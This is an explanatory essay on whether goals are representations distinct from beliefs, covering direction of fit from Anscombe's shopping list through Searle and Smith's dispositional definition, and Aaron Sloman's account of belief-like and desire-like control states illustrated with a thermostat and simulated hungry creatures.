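# Goals as representations: how they differ from beliefs, and whether simple organisms have them

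## What does it mean to call a goal a representation?

On a common view in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a goal is a representation. It is something inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for a way things could be, and its role is to make things that way or keep them so. A belief is also a representation, but its role is to match the way things already are. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman developed this account in detail and meant it to cover animals and machines as well as people. People almost certainly have goals. It is much less clear whether a reflex involves a goal or a bacterium has one, because that depends on what it takes to represent something.

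### One content, two attitudes

Suppose one person believes an office door is shut, and another wants it shut. Both attitudes concern the door's being shut, which philosophers call a state of affairs, meaning a way things are or could be. A state of affairs need not obtain. If the door is open, its being shut is still a way things could be, so someone can want it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls a state of affairs that obtains a fact.

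Beliefs and desires are both representations, that is, internal states that stand for something and can fail to match it. The possibility of mismatch is essential. A puddle under a leaking pipe is a reliable sign of the leak, but it can't be wrong about the pipe. If a door is open, someone who believes it is shut has a false belief, while someone who wants it shut has a desire that is unsatisfied but not false, and has made no error about the door.

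The content of a representation is what it stands for. Here the belief and the desire have the same content, so the difference between them must lie in how each person holds it. Archer illustrates this in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* with the sentences "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" Most philosophers would say that the two sentences share a proposition, something true or false, which a speaker asserts with the first and commands with the second. (Archer doubts that the shared element is a proposition, but agrees that the sentences share something.) The difference between believing and wanting affects what a person can infer. Suppose that if the door is shut, Professor Smith is away. Someone who believes the door is shut can conclude that Smith is away, but someone who merely wants it shut can conclude nothing about Smith, because the door may still be open.

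Many other attitudes divide the same way, with suspecting and expecting on the side of belief and wishing and hoping on the side of desire. An attitude doesn't have to be conscious at every moment. A person may want to propose to a partner for months but think about it only now and then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A goal, in the strict sense, is likewise an enduring representation of a state to be produced, preserved or prevented. The person who wants the door shut may go to find the key, answer a phone call on the way, and still have the goal when they return. Once the door is shut, the goal may be to keep it shut or to stop the wind from blowing it open.

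### The shopping list

The standard illustration of the difference comes from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. *Intention* (1957) describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If nothing goes wrong, the two lists will contain the same items, and no one could tell from the items alone which list was whose.

A shopping list differs from a detective's record of what the shopper buys in what should be corrected when there is a mismatch. Suppose a man has butter on his list but buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should cross out the word. In *Against representations with two directions of fit*, Laitinen says that the shopper treats the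 list as fixed and alters the basket, whereas the detective alters the list to match the basket.

A shopper's list is an order if his wife wrote it and an expression of his own intention if he did, but Anscombe held that its relation to the things he buys is the same either way. What kind of list it is depends on whether the list or the purchases have to change to match the other when they disagree, not on who wrote it. Anscombe also did not count every disagreement as an error. She wrote that the mistake lies in the man's performance "if this and this alone constitutes a mistake", where "this" is the disagreement between the list and what he buys. A shopper who finds that the town has run out of butter has presumably made no mistake.

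Anscombe's example belongs to an inquiry into practical knowledge, the knowledge that people have of their own intentional actions without having to look at what they are doing, and not to a theory of belief and desire. Richard Moran and Martin Stone argued in 2009 that the modern distinction is not in her book. Laitinen grants that they may be right about her view of practical knowledge in general, but replies that the shopping case does contain what later writers took from it, because it relates the same two items, things listed and things bought, with the priority reversed. That seems a fair reading of the example.

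### The phrase "direction of fit"

Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Anscombe did not use the phrase, which appeared four years before her book with a different meaning. Austin (1953), in *How to Talk*, distinguished several things a speaker might be doing in saying a simple sentence such as "1227 is a rhombus", where the number picks out some item. The speaker may start with the item and look for a name that fits it, or start with the name and look for an item that fits. Austin compared this to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut. If someone hands over a specimen and asks what it is, the answer "a daphnia" (a water flea) fits a name to an item. If someone hands over a slide and asks for the daphnia in it, the task is to fit an item to a name. In both cases the speaker ends by making an assertion, so Austin's distinction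 is between kinds of assertion and has nothing to do with wanting.

The phrase "direction of fit" acquired its present sense in 1975, when Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* applied it to the whole range of things people do with words. With an assertion, the words are supposed to match the world. With a request or a promise, someone is supposed to make the world match the words. Searle adapted Anscombe's example of a shopper with a list of beans, butter, bacon and bread, and a detective who lists what he buys. If they later realise that the shopper bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't. For Searle, the direction of fit follows from the point of the act. An order is an attempt to get a hearer to do something, so the world has to change to match the words.

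The idea extends easily from words to states of mind. According to Laitinen, Bernard Williams described a similar argument as already familiar in 1966. Most philosophers quote the version Mark Platts published in 1979. Platts wrote that people should give up a belief that turns out to be false but may keep a desire that has not come true, in which case the world, "crudely, should be changed". Searle set out a general theory along these lines in *Intentionality* (1983), contrasting beliefs with desires and intentions.

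Goals share a direction of fit with both desires and intentions, but those two differ somewhat from each other. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, explains why Searle separates them. A desire for a glass of water is satisfied as soon as the person gets one, however it arrives. But a person who intends to lift their arm has not carried out the intention if somebody else hoists the arm with a rope and pulley, because the intention itself has to cause the movement.

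The usual labels are "mind-to-world" for belief and "world-to-mind" for desire. They are easy to confuse, because "mind-to-world" sounds like a mind acting on the world but means roughly the opposite. It is simpler to ask which is meant to change when the representation and the world disagree. A belief is meant to change to fit the world, while the world is meant to change to fit a goal. This distinction depends heavily on the word "meant", and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain that word without metaphor.

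### Goals in cognitive science

Philosophers mostly discuss desire here. Psychologists and computer scientists more often speak of goals, and some define them much as philosophers define desire. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, the psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed that emotions help a mind with many goals switch between them. On their definition, a goal is a symbolic representation of how the environment might be, and the system tries to make it that way. A plan is a series of steps that leads from the way things are now to the goal. Someone planning to catch a train therefore needs a representation of where they are now and another of being on the train. The first is like the detective's list, which is meant to match the world, and the second is like the shopper's list, which the shopper acts to fulfil.

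Taken literally, the definition covers only states to be achieved. But the goals Oatley and Johnson-Laird ascribe to mammals include staying in a suitable climate and avoiding predators, so they plainly meant to include states to be preserved or prevented. They did not require consciousness, since tying a shoelace involves a plan that is at least partly unconscious. Nor did they require learning. They credit a cuckoo that hatches in Britain with tacit knowledge, even though it flies to Africa at the end of the summer without training from its parents.

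The word "symbolic" has a stricter meaning. Oatley and Johnson-Laird call a signal in the mind symbolic when it has internal structure that helps determine what it denotes. In their theory, emotions depend on cruder signals. For example, when someone watching television in an empty house hears a door open, a signal spreads through the whole system and prepares it for escape. They say this signal denotes nothing and works purely as a cause, as a hormone does. If they are right, an internal state can have a large effect on what an animal does next without representing anything, so influencing behaviour is not enough to make a state a goal.

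Their treatment of instinct leaves the boundary less clear. They say that when a frightened animal freezes, it falls back on a default that evolution has wired into the system, and they describe such defaults as the best general plans for recurring situations. They do not say whether the wiring contains a representation of the state that freezing serves to bring about, such as the animal's safety.

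### Four things that people call goals

In ordinary speech and much of science, people use the word "goal" for represented aims, but also for needs, biological functions, and whatever end state a process happens to reach. Thirst provides an example of each use.

Someone who goes to the kitchen for a glass of water has a goal in the strict sense, which is a represented aim. Something in that person stands for having the water before they have it, and if the tap is dry, they may try the fridge.

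A need is a condition necessary for something else, such as survival, and it does not depend on anyone representing it. People and houseplants need water, and sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it.

One function of the kidneys is to regulate the body's water. Sloman ties the function of a part or state to the needs it serves, whereas the philosopher Ruth Millikan ties it to what natural selection favoured it for doing. On either account, a kidney can have a function without containing anything that stands for the right amount of water. Some philosophers, including Millikan, define a desire as a mental state whose function is to produce action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records. That definition does not imply that everything with a function has a desire or a goal.

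Finally, a goal can mean the end state that behaviour happens to reach. Water runs downhill to the sea and flows round most obstacles, but nobody thinks a river represents the sea. Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach or keep an end state despite disturbances, whether or not anything represents that state. People, too, can reach a state without wanting it. On the simplest theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics object that a woman with a stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that a person who wants something is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. This answers the objection but relies on beliefs, which are themselves representations. People also have desires that no behaviour serves, such as the desire that a committee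 decide in their favour regardless of what they do.

In a thirsty person, a need, a function, a reliable end state and a represented aim occur together, so it is natural to infer one from another. That inference is much less safe with simpler organisms and machines, where the first three may be present but the represented aim is in question. One disputed case is the hardwired goal, an aim that the structure of an organism or machine fixes in advance. The dispute is over whether the wiring represents the state it tends to bring about. The other is the bacterium, which can swim towards nutrients and away from harmful chemicals without a nervous system. The question is whether anything inside the cell represents the state that its swimming tends to reach.

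## How does Sloman distinguish goals from beliefs?

Sloman distinguishes goals from beliefs by the role each plays in controlling a system. He trained as a philosopher, took up AI around 1970, and came to ask what parts a machine would need to act as flexibly as a person does. His answer treats both beliefs and goals as control states, which are internal states that affect what a system does or would do in various circumstances. A belief supplies information about how things are, and a goal gets the system to change something or to keep it as it is. Sloman reworked this idea for about thirty years, and his definitions from different periods do not cover quite the same states.

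### Beliefs and motives in one program

An early version of the distinction appears in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), where Sloman sketched a mechanism that would simulate some general features of the human mind. He was describing how a program is organised, regardless of the hardware that runs it. The program has a store of factual beliefs and a store of motives. The beliefs describe the environment and the system itself, including records of what the system has done and predictions of what will happen. They may take the form of sentences, maps, diagrams or networks, and some may be wrong. The motivational store holds purposes, plans, principles and preferences, along with descriptions of situations to avoid. Sloman thought these need a symbolism too, because the system must consult them when deciding what to do.

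In Sloman's sketch, both stores hold representations, and they could use the same notation. Sloman even allowed some motivational information to be stored among the beliefs as a plain statement, such as "Jumping off objects is dangerous". Such a statement guides action only if the system has procedures that find it and use it at the right moment, for instance when someone standing on a wall is deciding how to get down. Reading the statement would not show whether it was working as a belief or as a motive; one would have to see which procedures use it, and for what.

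Sloman uses a trip to Liverpool to illustrate how a purpose leads to action. The system keeps a catalogue of its procedures and what each is typically good for, and a central process searches it for something that matches the purpose "Go to Liverpool". If nothing matches, the system can take on the further purpose of making a plan for going to Liverpool. This may match a procedure for constructing routes, which begins by finding an atlas that shows both the starting point and the destination. The purpose specifies the destination, but the system has to rely on its beliefs for the starting point, which is a matter of fact.

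Other procedures compare new beliefs with the system's unfulfilled purposes. A new belief may show that the system has already achieved a purpose, or that there is a quicker way to achieve it. For example, someone looking for a screwdriver as well as something to eat with is more likely to notice that the knife on the table would turn a screw. The system also keeps an index of the purposes behind each of its current actions. If it achieves a purpose by accident, it can look up the actions it started for that purpose and stop any that serve no other. Unlike confirming a belief, achieving a purpose often gives the system a reason to discard it.

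A motive may also produce no action. It may be too recent or too unimportant, the opportunity may never come, or a moral principle may override it. Some motives are conditional, like the intention to call a plumber if the pipe bursts, and the condition may never hold. Equating a system's motives with whatever is currently driving its behaviour would leave out all of these.

### Motives without a single master goal

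Sloman next turned to emotion. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that emotions arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. Merely imagining failing to get something can disturb whatever else a person is doing. A theory of emotion therefore first needs a theory of motives and the mechanisms that generate them.

In *Motives, Mechanisms, and Emotions* (1987), Sloman used "motivator" as an umbrella term. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, quote his definition of motivators as "mechanisms and representations that tend to produce or modify or select between actions". The definition gives beliefs a supporting role, as information that motivators use to do this. Because it includes mechanisms as well as representations, "motivator" is broader than "goal" in the strict sense. Some motivators generate new motives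 and others compare existing ones. For example, a policy of putting safety before speed may settle which of two motives a driver acts on without specifying a destination.

According to Beaudoin and Sloman, people have several motivators that do not derive from any others, so no single top-level goal can explain everything a person does. This is one of the main ways people differ from the device Sloman used to explain the difference between belief-like and desire-like states.

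### The adjustable thermostat

*The Mind as a Control System* (1993) presents the mind as a control system made up of many coexisting states that vary independently and affect one another. A thermostat with a knob is a very simple example. Its sensor (S1) responds to the temperature of the room (E1) and produces an internal state, B1, which Sloman calls belief-like. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and B1 is the amount of bend. The knob sets another internal state, D1, which Sloman calls desire-like. The relation between B1 and D1 determines the output (O1), which switches the heater on or off and so changes the temperature of the room.

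Suppose the room is at 17°C and someone has turned the knob to 20°C. One cycle might then go like this:

| Stage | Room (E1) | Belief-like state (B1) | Desire-like state (D1) | Heater (O1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17°C | 17°C | 20°C | On |
| Room warms | 19°C | 19°C | 20°C | On |
| Room reaches the setting | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C | Off |
| Room cools | 18°C | 18°C | 20°C | On |

B1 changes with the room's temperature, while D1 stays where the knob set it. When the two differ, the heater changes the room's temperature, and nothing in the device adjusts D1 to match it.

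The difference between B1 and D1 is easiest to see when one of them is accidentally raised to 25°C. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, B1 may rise to 25°C while the rest of the room stays at 17°C. The heater then stays off even though the room is cold, and the remedy is to move the lamp. If someone instead brushes against the knob and turns D1 up to 25°C, the heater comes on and runs until the room reaches that temperature. This may be a nuisance, but the thermostat has not registered the temperature wrongly.

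In a digital thermostat, B1 and D1 may both be numbers in the same memory chip. An engineer could not tell from the numbers alone which was the reading and which was the target, just as nobody could tell the shopper's list from the detective's by the items alone. She would have to find out which number the sensor updates and how the program uses each.

Sloman calls it silly to argue about whether the thermostat really wants the room to be at 20°C. Everyday words like "desire" cover a cluster of abilities that usually go together in people, and ordinary usage doesn't settle how many of them a thing must have before the word applies. It is more useful to ask which of these abilities the thermostat has. It has a state that guides its output towards a particular temperature, and someone can change that state without rebuilding the device. But it can't form a new desire, put one off or weigh one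 against another. Its "desire" also varies only along a single scale, so it could not represent a door being shut or a friend not being offended. Calling the state "desire-like" means that it resembles a desire in one respect, despite these differences.

This seems the right way to treat a dispute over the word "desire", but it doesn't settle whether D1 represents a temperature. That depends on what D1 does and on what it takes to represent something.

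In his 1978 book, Sloman complained about computer models that represent hunger as a single numerical variable. He wrote that human hunger is much more complicated and depends partly on culture. For example, hungry people in some communities will happily eat caterpillars or snails, while very hungry people elsewhere find them quite unappetising.

### Two ways to remove a mismatch

In 2001 Sloman helped build simulated creatures whose hunger was more or less a number. In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) sought to define affective states, which include desires, moods and emotions. They worried that starting from familiar human examples would rule out the fear or hunger of an insect, so they looked for a role that such states could play in any system, however it was built.

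Scheutz and Sloman also held that a representation must be capable of failing to match reality. In some cases a system can detect a mismatch, and detecting it may tend to cause behaviour that reduces it. There are two main ways to reduce it: the system has a belief-like state if the behaviour changes the representation to fit reality, and a desire-like state if the behaviour changes reality to fit the representation. They describe this as a first approximation.

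The definition replaces the troublesome word "meant" with a claim about causes. Anscombe's shopper ought to change what is in his basket if it doesn't match his list, but Scheutz and Sloman describe only what a mismatch tends to cause once a system detects it. An observer could in principle find that out by watching the system or taking it apart.

A system cannot detect a mismatch by comparing a representation directly with the world. The thermostat detects that the room is colder than the setting by comparing D1 with B1, both of which are inside it. A person who believes that a door is shut, and then feels a draught, compares an old belief with new evidence. Correcting a belief in this way takes at least two sources of information, and the thermostat has only one. Nothing in it corrects B1 by checking it against a better measurement of the room. The strip just bends as the temperature changes.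 So the 2001 definition, taken strictly, fits D1 well and B1 rather badly, even though B1 is Sloman's simplest example of a belief-like state.

Scheutz and Sloman applied the definition to an artificial creature that uses up energy and has to find food. A state that represents the creature's current energy level is not affective, and neither is one that represents where the food is. Now suppose the creature also has a target level of energy. It can measure how far it is below the target and use the difference to control how strongly food attracts it. Scheutz and Sloman call that measure a representation of hunger, and they count it as affective because of this use. It might switch food-seeking on at a certain threshold, or it might strengthen the attraction gradually. (They went on to test a hunger state of this kind in a simulation.)

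A single record can play both roles. Suppose an animal keeps track of how often it comes across food. While it is gathering this information, the record is part of a belief-like state. When it uses the record to adjust how hungry it must be before it starts to search, the record is part of an affective state. This develops the point about "Jumping off objects is dangerous". How a system stores an item does not determine the item's role, and that role can change from one moment to the next.

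Scheutz and Sloman's use of a number for the creature's hunger is compatible with Sloman's 1978 criticism of similar-looking models, because they claim much less for their number than the earlier modellers seemed to claim for theirs. They put "hunger" in quotation marks and say that a measurement taken straight from a sensor belongs to a primitive, "limiting case" class of representations. The number resembles human hunger in its effect on how the creature responds to food, but in little else.

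### Defining the states by their functions

Two years later, Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Scheutz wrote *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*, which defines the two kinds of state by their functions. A desire-like state has the function of getting the system to change or preserve something, either in the world or in the system itself. A belief-like state has the function of supplying information that desire-like states can use to fulfill theirs. The paper uses "function" in Sloman's sense, which ties it to needs.

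Defining belief-like and desire-like states by their functions handles breakdowns better than defining them by their tendencies. Suppose dirt jams the thermostat's metal strip, so that B1 stays at 17°C whatever happens in the room. If belief-like states were those that tend to change to fit reality, B1 would stop being belief-like just when we most want to say it is wrong. But B1 still has the function of supplying the temperature, and is failing to perform it. Similarly, if a fuse blows in the heater, D1 can no longer get the room warmed, but that is still its function. The functional definition also removes the difficulty about mismatches, since B1 can supply information without anything in the thermostat checking it.

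Sloman defines belief-like states in terms of desire-like ones. This isn't circular, because his definition of a desire-like state doesn't mention beliefs. But it does give desire a kind of priority, since a state that could never be of use to any desire-like state would not count as belief-like, however accurately it reflected the world.

In Sloman's account, belief and desire can be pictured as involving opposite directions of causation. Changes in the world cause changes in a belief, while a desire causes changes in the world. The thermostat contains both, since the room's temperature affects B1 through the sensor and D1 affects the room's temperature through the heater.

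The direction of causation is not enough to distinguish B1 from D1, because causes in the thermostat run both ways. B1 helps to change the room, since the heater would stay off if B1 were high enough. The room can also change D1, if the cold prompts someone to turn up the knob. B1 is belief-like because its job is to register the temperature, and its effect on the heater depends on its doing so. D1 has no such job, so a setting of 20°C is not mistaken when the room is at 17°C.

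### Hunger and an apple

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz use an apple to explain the difference between sensors that detect needs and sensors that detect other facts. When an animal's body runs short of food, a need sensor registers the shortage and produces a state whose function is to start activity that will correct it. When the animal sees an apple, its eyes supply information that can serve any of several needs, and what the animal does with it depends on what else is going on in the animal. A hungry animal may eat the apple, a well-fed one may leave it alone, and a monkey under attack might throw it.

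Hunger, by contrast, can make an animal search for food when none is in sight, without a fact sensor triggering the search. It is also much more closely linked to one need. A shortage of food is as much a fact as the presence of an apple, and a vet could measure it with a blood test and record it. That record would be belief-like. The animal's own need sensor may respond to the same chemical in the blood, but its signal has the function of getting the animal to eat.

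The sight of food often starts action, as when a person who has just had dinner sees a cake and reaches for it. Sloman's account would naturally explain this by saying that the person already had a standing liking for cake, and that seeing one activated it. Someone who disliked cake could receive the same information from their eyes and not reach for it.

The chapter also defines positive and negative affective states. A state is positive for a system if being in it, or moving towards it, makes the system do things that tend to prolong the state or bring it about, and negative if this makes the system do things that tend to end or prevent it. For example, a cat in a patch of sunlight stays there and may shift as the sun moves, while a person who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away. Scheutz and Sloman had already linked enjoyment to a disposition to preserve or repeat something, and pain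 to a disposition to end or avoid it. Neither text includes conscious feeling in the definition, so quite simple machines could have positive and negative states in this sense.

Affect in this sense is much more common than goals. The cat may stay in the sun without any stored description of being warm. Desire-like states are also a broader class than goals. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz include moods, attitudes, pleasures and pains among them. An irritable mood makes a person more likely to snap at others, but the mood need not specify any state of affairs that snapping would achieve. A goal in the strict sense is a desire-like state that does specify a state of affairs.

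### Imagining and planning

Besides belief-like and desire-like states, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz recognise imagination-like and plan-like states, which function as neither beliefs nor desires. A person can picture an office door painted red without believing that it is red or wanting it to be. If the door is actually green, the mismatch doesn't tend to make the person change the picture or repaint the door.

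A plan-like state represents a way of doing something. People often make plans that they don't carry out. A traveller may work out how to get to Liverpool by train and by car, then stay at home. A crime novelist can plan a burglary with no thought of committing one. A plan begins to govern behaviour when a desire-like state leads the person to adopt it. Each step may then itself become a goal, such as being at the station by nine. Sloman's 1978 sketch already allowed for plan-like states, since the system it describes could represent possible actions while planning and examine them before acting.

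States of these kinds can still affect behaviour. Picturing the red door may make someone want one, and planning a journey may show that it would take too long. The effects of these states depend on how the system uses them, and using them requires a fairly elaborate system. In the thermostat, D1 controls the heater whatever its value, so setting the knob to 25°C to represent a mere possibility would also make the thermostat heat the room to 25°C. Scheutz and Sloman call an architecture "deliberative" if it can represent and reason about things that do not exist and about possible future states. They contrast this with "reactive" architectures, such as those of insects, and think simple affective states can exist in either.

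### Hume's claim about belief and action

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can never move anyone to act. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote. Philosophers often take this to mean that no belief leads to action without a desire. Sloman reads it as a claim about causes in a control system, namely that belief-like states do not start any action unless some desire-like state is also active.

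The thermostat shows why this is plausible. Suppose B1 stands at 17°C and there is no D1. The reading alone does not determine whether the heater should be on or off, because 17°C is too cold if the setting is 20°C and too warm if it is 15°C. A more accurate reading or more facts about the room would not settle the question.

Sloman had made a similar point in 1978, when he wrote that a creature without wants, preferences, dislikes, decision-making strategies or reflexes would have no basis for deliberating or acting. Since he included reflexes in this list, he did not think that every movement needs an explicit desire. He also pointed out that a system would never begin to act if it had to deliberate about whether to act on each of its purposes, and then about whether to act on the result. In at least some cases, therefore, a purpose must trigger a suitable procedure automatically.

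The causal reading of Hume's claim is useful for working out how to build a system that acts, but it does little to settle the dispute over whether a moral belief can move a person by itself. Some philosophers hold that it can. On their view, someone who realises that they have promised to help a friend may go and help simply because of that realisation, without any separate desire. This view is hard to state using the functional definitions, because any state that has the function of getting someone to act is to that extent desire-like. Sloman could say that the realisation has a desire-like function as well as a belief-like one, or that it activates a standing disposition to keep promises. His opponents could accept either description and say it was what they had meant all along. The causal reading also leaves out Hume's claim that reason *ought* to serve the passions, which a description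 of causes cannot establish.

### Producing, preserving and preventing

It is unclear where the phrase "produce, preserve or prevent" first appeared, though its parts turn up separately in Sloman's work. The motivational store he described in 1978 includes descriptions of situations to be avoided. Scheutz and Sloman write of a sensed state "to be maintained or prevented", and in the 2003 definition the system changes or preserves something. The closest match is in a 2009 note, where Sloman defines a motive as a specification of something to be achieved, prevented or maintained, which is the same idea with slightly different verbs. This definition is narrower than that of a desire-like state because it requires a specification, so it would exclude an irritable mood.

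The three verbs cover situations that differ under a mismatch definition. A system with something to achieve starts with a mismatch, such as a room at 17°C when the setting is 20°C, but a system with something to maintain may have no mismatch for hours. Someone who wants a door to stay shut has nothing to do until the wind blows it open, so until then the desire consists in what the person would do if it opened.

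Prevention is hard to fit to the rule that a desire-like state leads a system to change the world to match the representation. Suppose a climber's motive is to prevent a fall. If the motive represents falling, the rule is reversed, because the climber's situation doesn't match the representation while all goes well, and the climber has to act when it threatens to match. One solution is to say that the motive represents staying on the rock, so that a slip creates a mismatch in the usual way. Another is to say that the motive represents falling but has a further part that marks falling as something to avoid. The 1978 book's descriptions of situations to be avoided suggest the second solution, in which a goal needs some way of indicating what the system is to do about the state it represents.

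## Does direction of fit really separate goals from beliefs?

The world is "meant" to change to fit a goal, but "meant" can't imply a duty here, since objects such as doors have no duties. Since the 1980s philosophers have tried to replace the word with an exact definition, but most of their proposals have met counterexamples. Many of the same counterexamples also apply to Sloman's way of telling goals from beliefs.

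### Smith's definition

The best-known proposal comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by how they tend to respond to a conflicting perception. For any content p, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to bring about p. Suppose two people see an office door standing open, when one had believed it was shut and the other wants it shut. The first will normally lose the belief, while the second will keep the desire and may shut the door.

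Smith used this definition to argue that every reason that motivates someone to act involves a desire. According to Smith, having such a reason means having a goal, having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and only desires are such states.

Smith's phrase "a perception with the content that not-p" is clumsy but deliberate. Sobel and Copp (2001) point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that anyone who perceives that the road is wet already believes it is. If Smith had written that beliefs give way when people perceive that not-p, he would have been using belief to explain belief. The longer phrase avoids this circularity because someone who suspects an illusion can have a perception with the content that the road is wet without believing that it is.

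A perception that contradicts a belief does not always drive the belief out. On a hot day a dry road often looks as if it has puddles on it, but an experienced driver who sees the apparent water has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A perception drives out a belief only if the person takes the perception to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate looks very much like having another belief.

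### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Some beliefs survive even when the person admits that appearances are against them. In one of Sobel and Copp's examples, Fred sees black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but is still sure it won't rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary would change his mind. If Smith's definition is right, it seems neither man believes what he is sure of, and Fred merely wishes for a dry day. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, gives the more sympathetic case of someone who has trusted a friend for years and responds to signs of the friend's guilt by looking for reasons to doubt the signs.

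In other cases the problem is reversed, and a desire tends to lapse when the person sees that it isn't satisfied. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, then switches to another team. While she supports them she wants them to win, but seeing them lose tends to destroy that desire. Perhaps she really wants to be on the winning side, whichever side that is. Sobel and Copp reply that she can only get this by wanting a particular team to win, and that is the desire that lapses. In one of Frost's examples, someone wants a car to be red now and sees that it isn't. Nothing can make it red at that moment, so the desire tends to lapse. The person may go on to want the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire.

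Smith wrote only of tendencies, which need not show themselves every time. A glass wrapped in newspaper is still fragile. Perhaps Fred's belief does tend to give way, but his faith in the forecast keeps it in place. This defence is reasonable for Fred but poor for Jim, because a tendency that would not show itself under any circumstances is hard to distinguish from no tendency at all.

Smith also suggested that betting can reveal desires, because someone who wants p will buy a ticket in a lottery that offers p as a prize. This doesn't help much with Sue, who wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, since no lottery could award that as a prize.

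Desires that are already satisfied raise a different problem. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates argues that people cannot desire what they have, and that a healthy man who claims to want health really wants to go on being healthy. Smith can avoid this conclusion by saying that if the man fell ill, he would still want health and would call a doctor. But Smith's definition covers only what happens when someone perceives that not-p, and perceiving that p matters too. A runner who wants to finish a marathon stops wanting it once she sees that she has crossed the line, while her belief that she has finished becomes firmer. For desires of this sort, perceiving success removes the desire and leaves the belief, which is the reverse of what happens at the open door.

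### What dislodges a belief?

Sobel and Copp think the counterexamples come from a dilemma about what dislodges a belief that p. If it is a belief that not-p, the direction-of-fit test gives the right results but is circular, because it uses belief to explain belief. If it is only an appearance that not-p, the test isn't circular, but it gives the wrong result for the driver on the hot road, who still believes the road is dry when it looks wet.

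Beliefs tend to yield to contrary beliefs, while people can knowingly want two incompatible things without giving up either. But a state that yields to another with the opposite content need not be a belief. A new desire not to visit Paris may well dislodge an intention to visit it, and a settled contentment with never having seen Paris may dislodge the desire to see it. Defining a belief that p as a state that yields to a perception the person takes as evidence for not-p would be circular, because taking something as evidence means believing that it counts in favour of a conclusion.

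The circularity does little harm if the definition is only meant to describe a difference between two things that everyone can already recognise. Lloyd Humberstone, whose own theory comes up below, read Smith as attempting only that. The circularity matters much more if we want to use the definition to decide whether a bacterium has goals, because nobody knows beforehand which of a bacterium's states, if any, are beliefs.

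### Putting the "should" back

Other philosophers keep the normative language and try to explain it. Searle wrote that a false belief is at fault, whereas an unfulfilled desire is "so to speak, the fault of the world". This view handles Fred's case easily, because if it is going to rain, his belief is at fault, however firmly he holds it.

It is harder to say what kind of fault this is. It can't be a moral one because, as Frost observes, there is no moral sense in which the world ought to change to satisfy someone's desire to commit a murder out of curiosity. The standard also can't be what is good for the person or for survival, since a false belief may be good in both ways and still be false. Frost thinks the best candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the one a score sets for a pianist. A pianist who plays Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata incorrectly to amuse a friend may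 have done nothing that he ought not to have done.

Even the standard of correctness applies unevenly to beliefs and goals. Anscombe mentions a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be incorrect. Someone with a false belief, by contrast, always has a belief that is incorrect. Frost concludes that talk of two opposite directions suggests a symmetry that doesn't exist. On this reading, Anscombe was comparing a mistake in judgment, which is a flaw in a state of mind, with a mistake in performance, which is a flaw in something a person does.

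Sobel and Copp raise a more basic objection to the rule that people ought to hold a belief only if it is true, but may properly hold a desire that is unsatisfied. A true belief and a satisfied desire both match the world, so the rule assumes that we can already tell truth from satisfaction, which is what it was supposed to explain. They add that if beliefs and desires answer to different norms, some difference in what they are must explain why. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, still defends a normative account. For simple systems, though, Sobel and Copp's argument seems stronger. An engineer who says that a thermostat's reading should match the room's temperature says so because of what the reading does in the device.

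### Humberstone and Velleman

Humberstone's *Direction of Fit* (1992) finds the source of the "should" in people's own intentions. He proposed that beliefs and desires each come with a higher-order intention, which is an intention concerning another of one's attitudes. Where B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the stroke for "given that", the two intentions are:

- for belief: Intend (not-Bp / not-p)
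- for desire: Intend (p / Wp)

Someone who believes that the door is shut intends not to believe this if the door is open, while someone who wants the door shut intends that it be shut, given that they want this.

The second formula has trouble with desires that people disown. A man who has given up smoking may badly want a cigarette but have no intention of having one. According to Frost, Humberstone conceded that "intend" was not quite the right word but never supplied a better one. Intention also has the direction of fit of a goal, so Humberstone is explaining direction of fit with a state that already has one. Gregory argues that the theory faces a problem similar to the standard objection to Smith's. The theory also implies that a dog that expects its dinner must have an intention about its own expectations, which is a lot to require of a simple mind.

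J. David Velleman argued that believing and wanting differ in how a mind regards a content. A person who believes that the door is shut regards this as true, while a person who wants it shut regards it as something to be made true. This describes the two attitudes well, but it doesn't separate belief from other states in which a person regards a content as true. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the door is shut also regards this as true in Velleman's sense, without being committed to it. In Frost's view, nothing in Velleman's account has to fit anything else, so the account is no longer about direction of fit.

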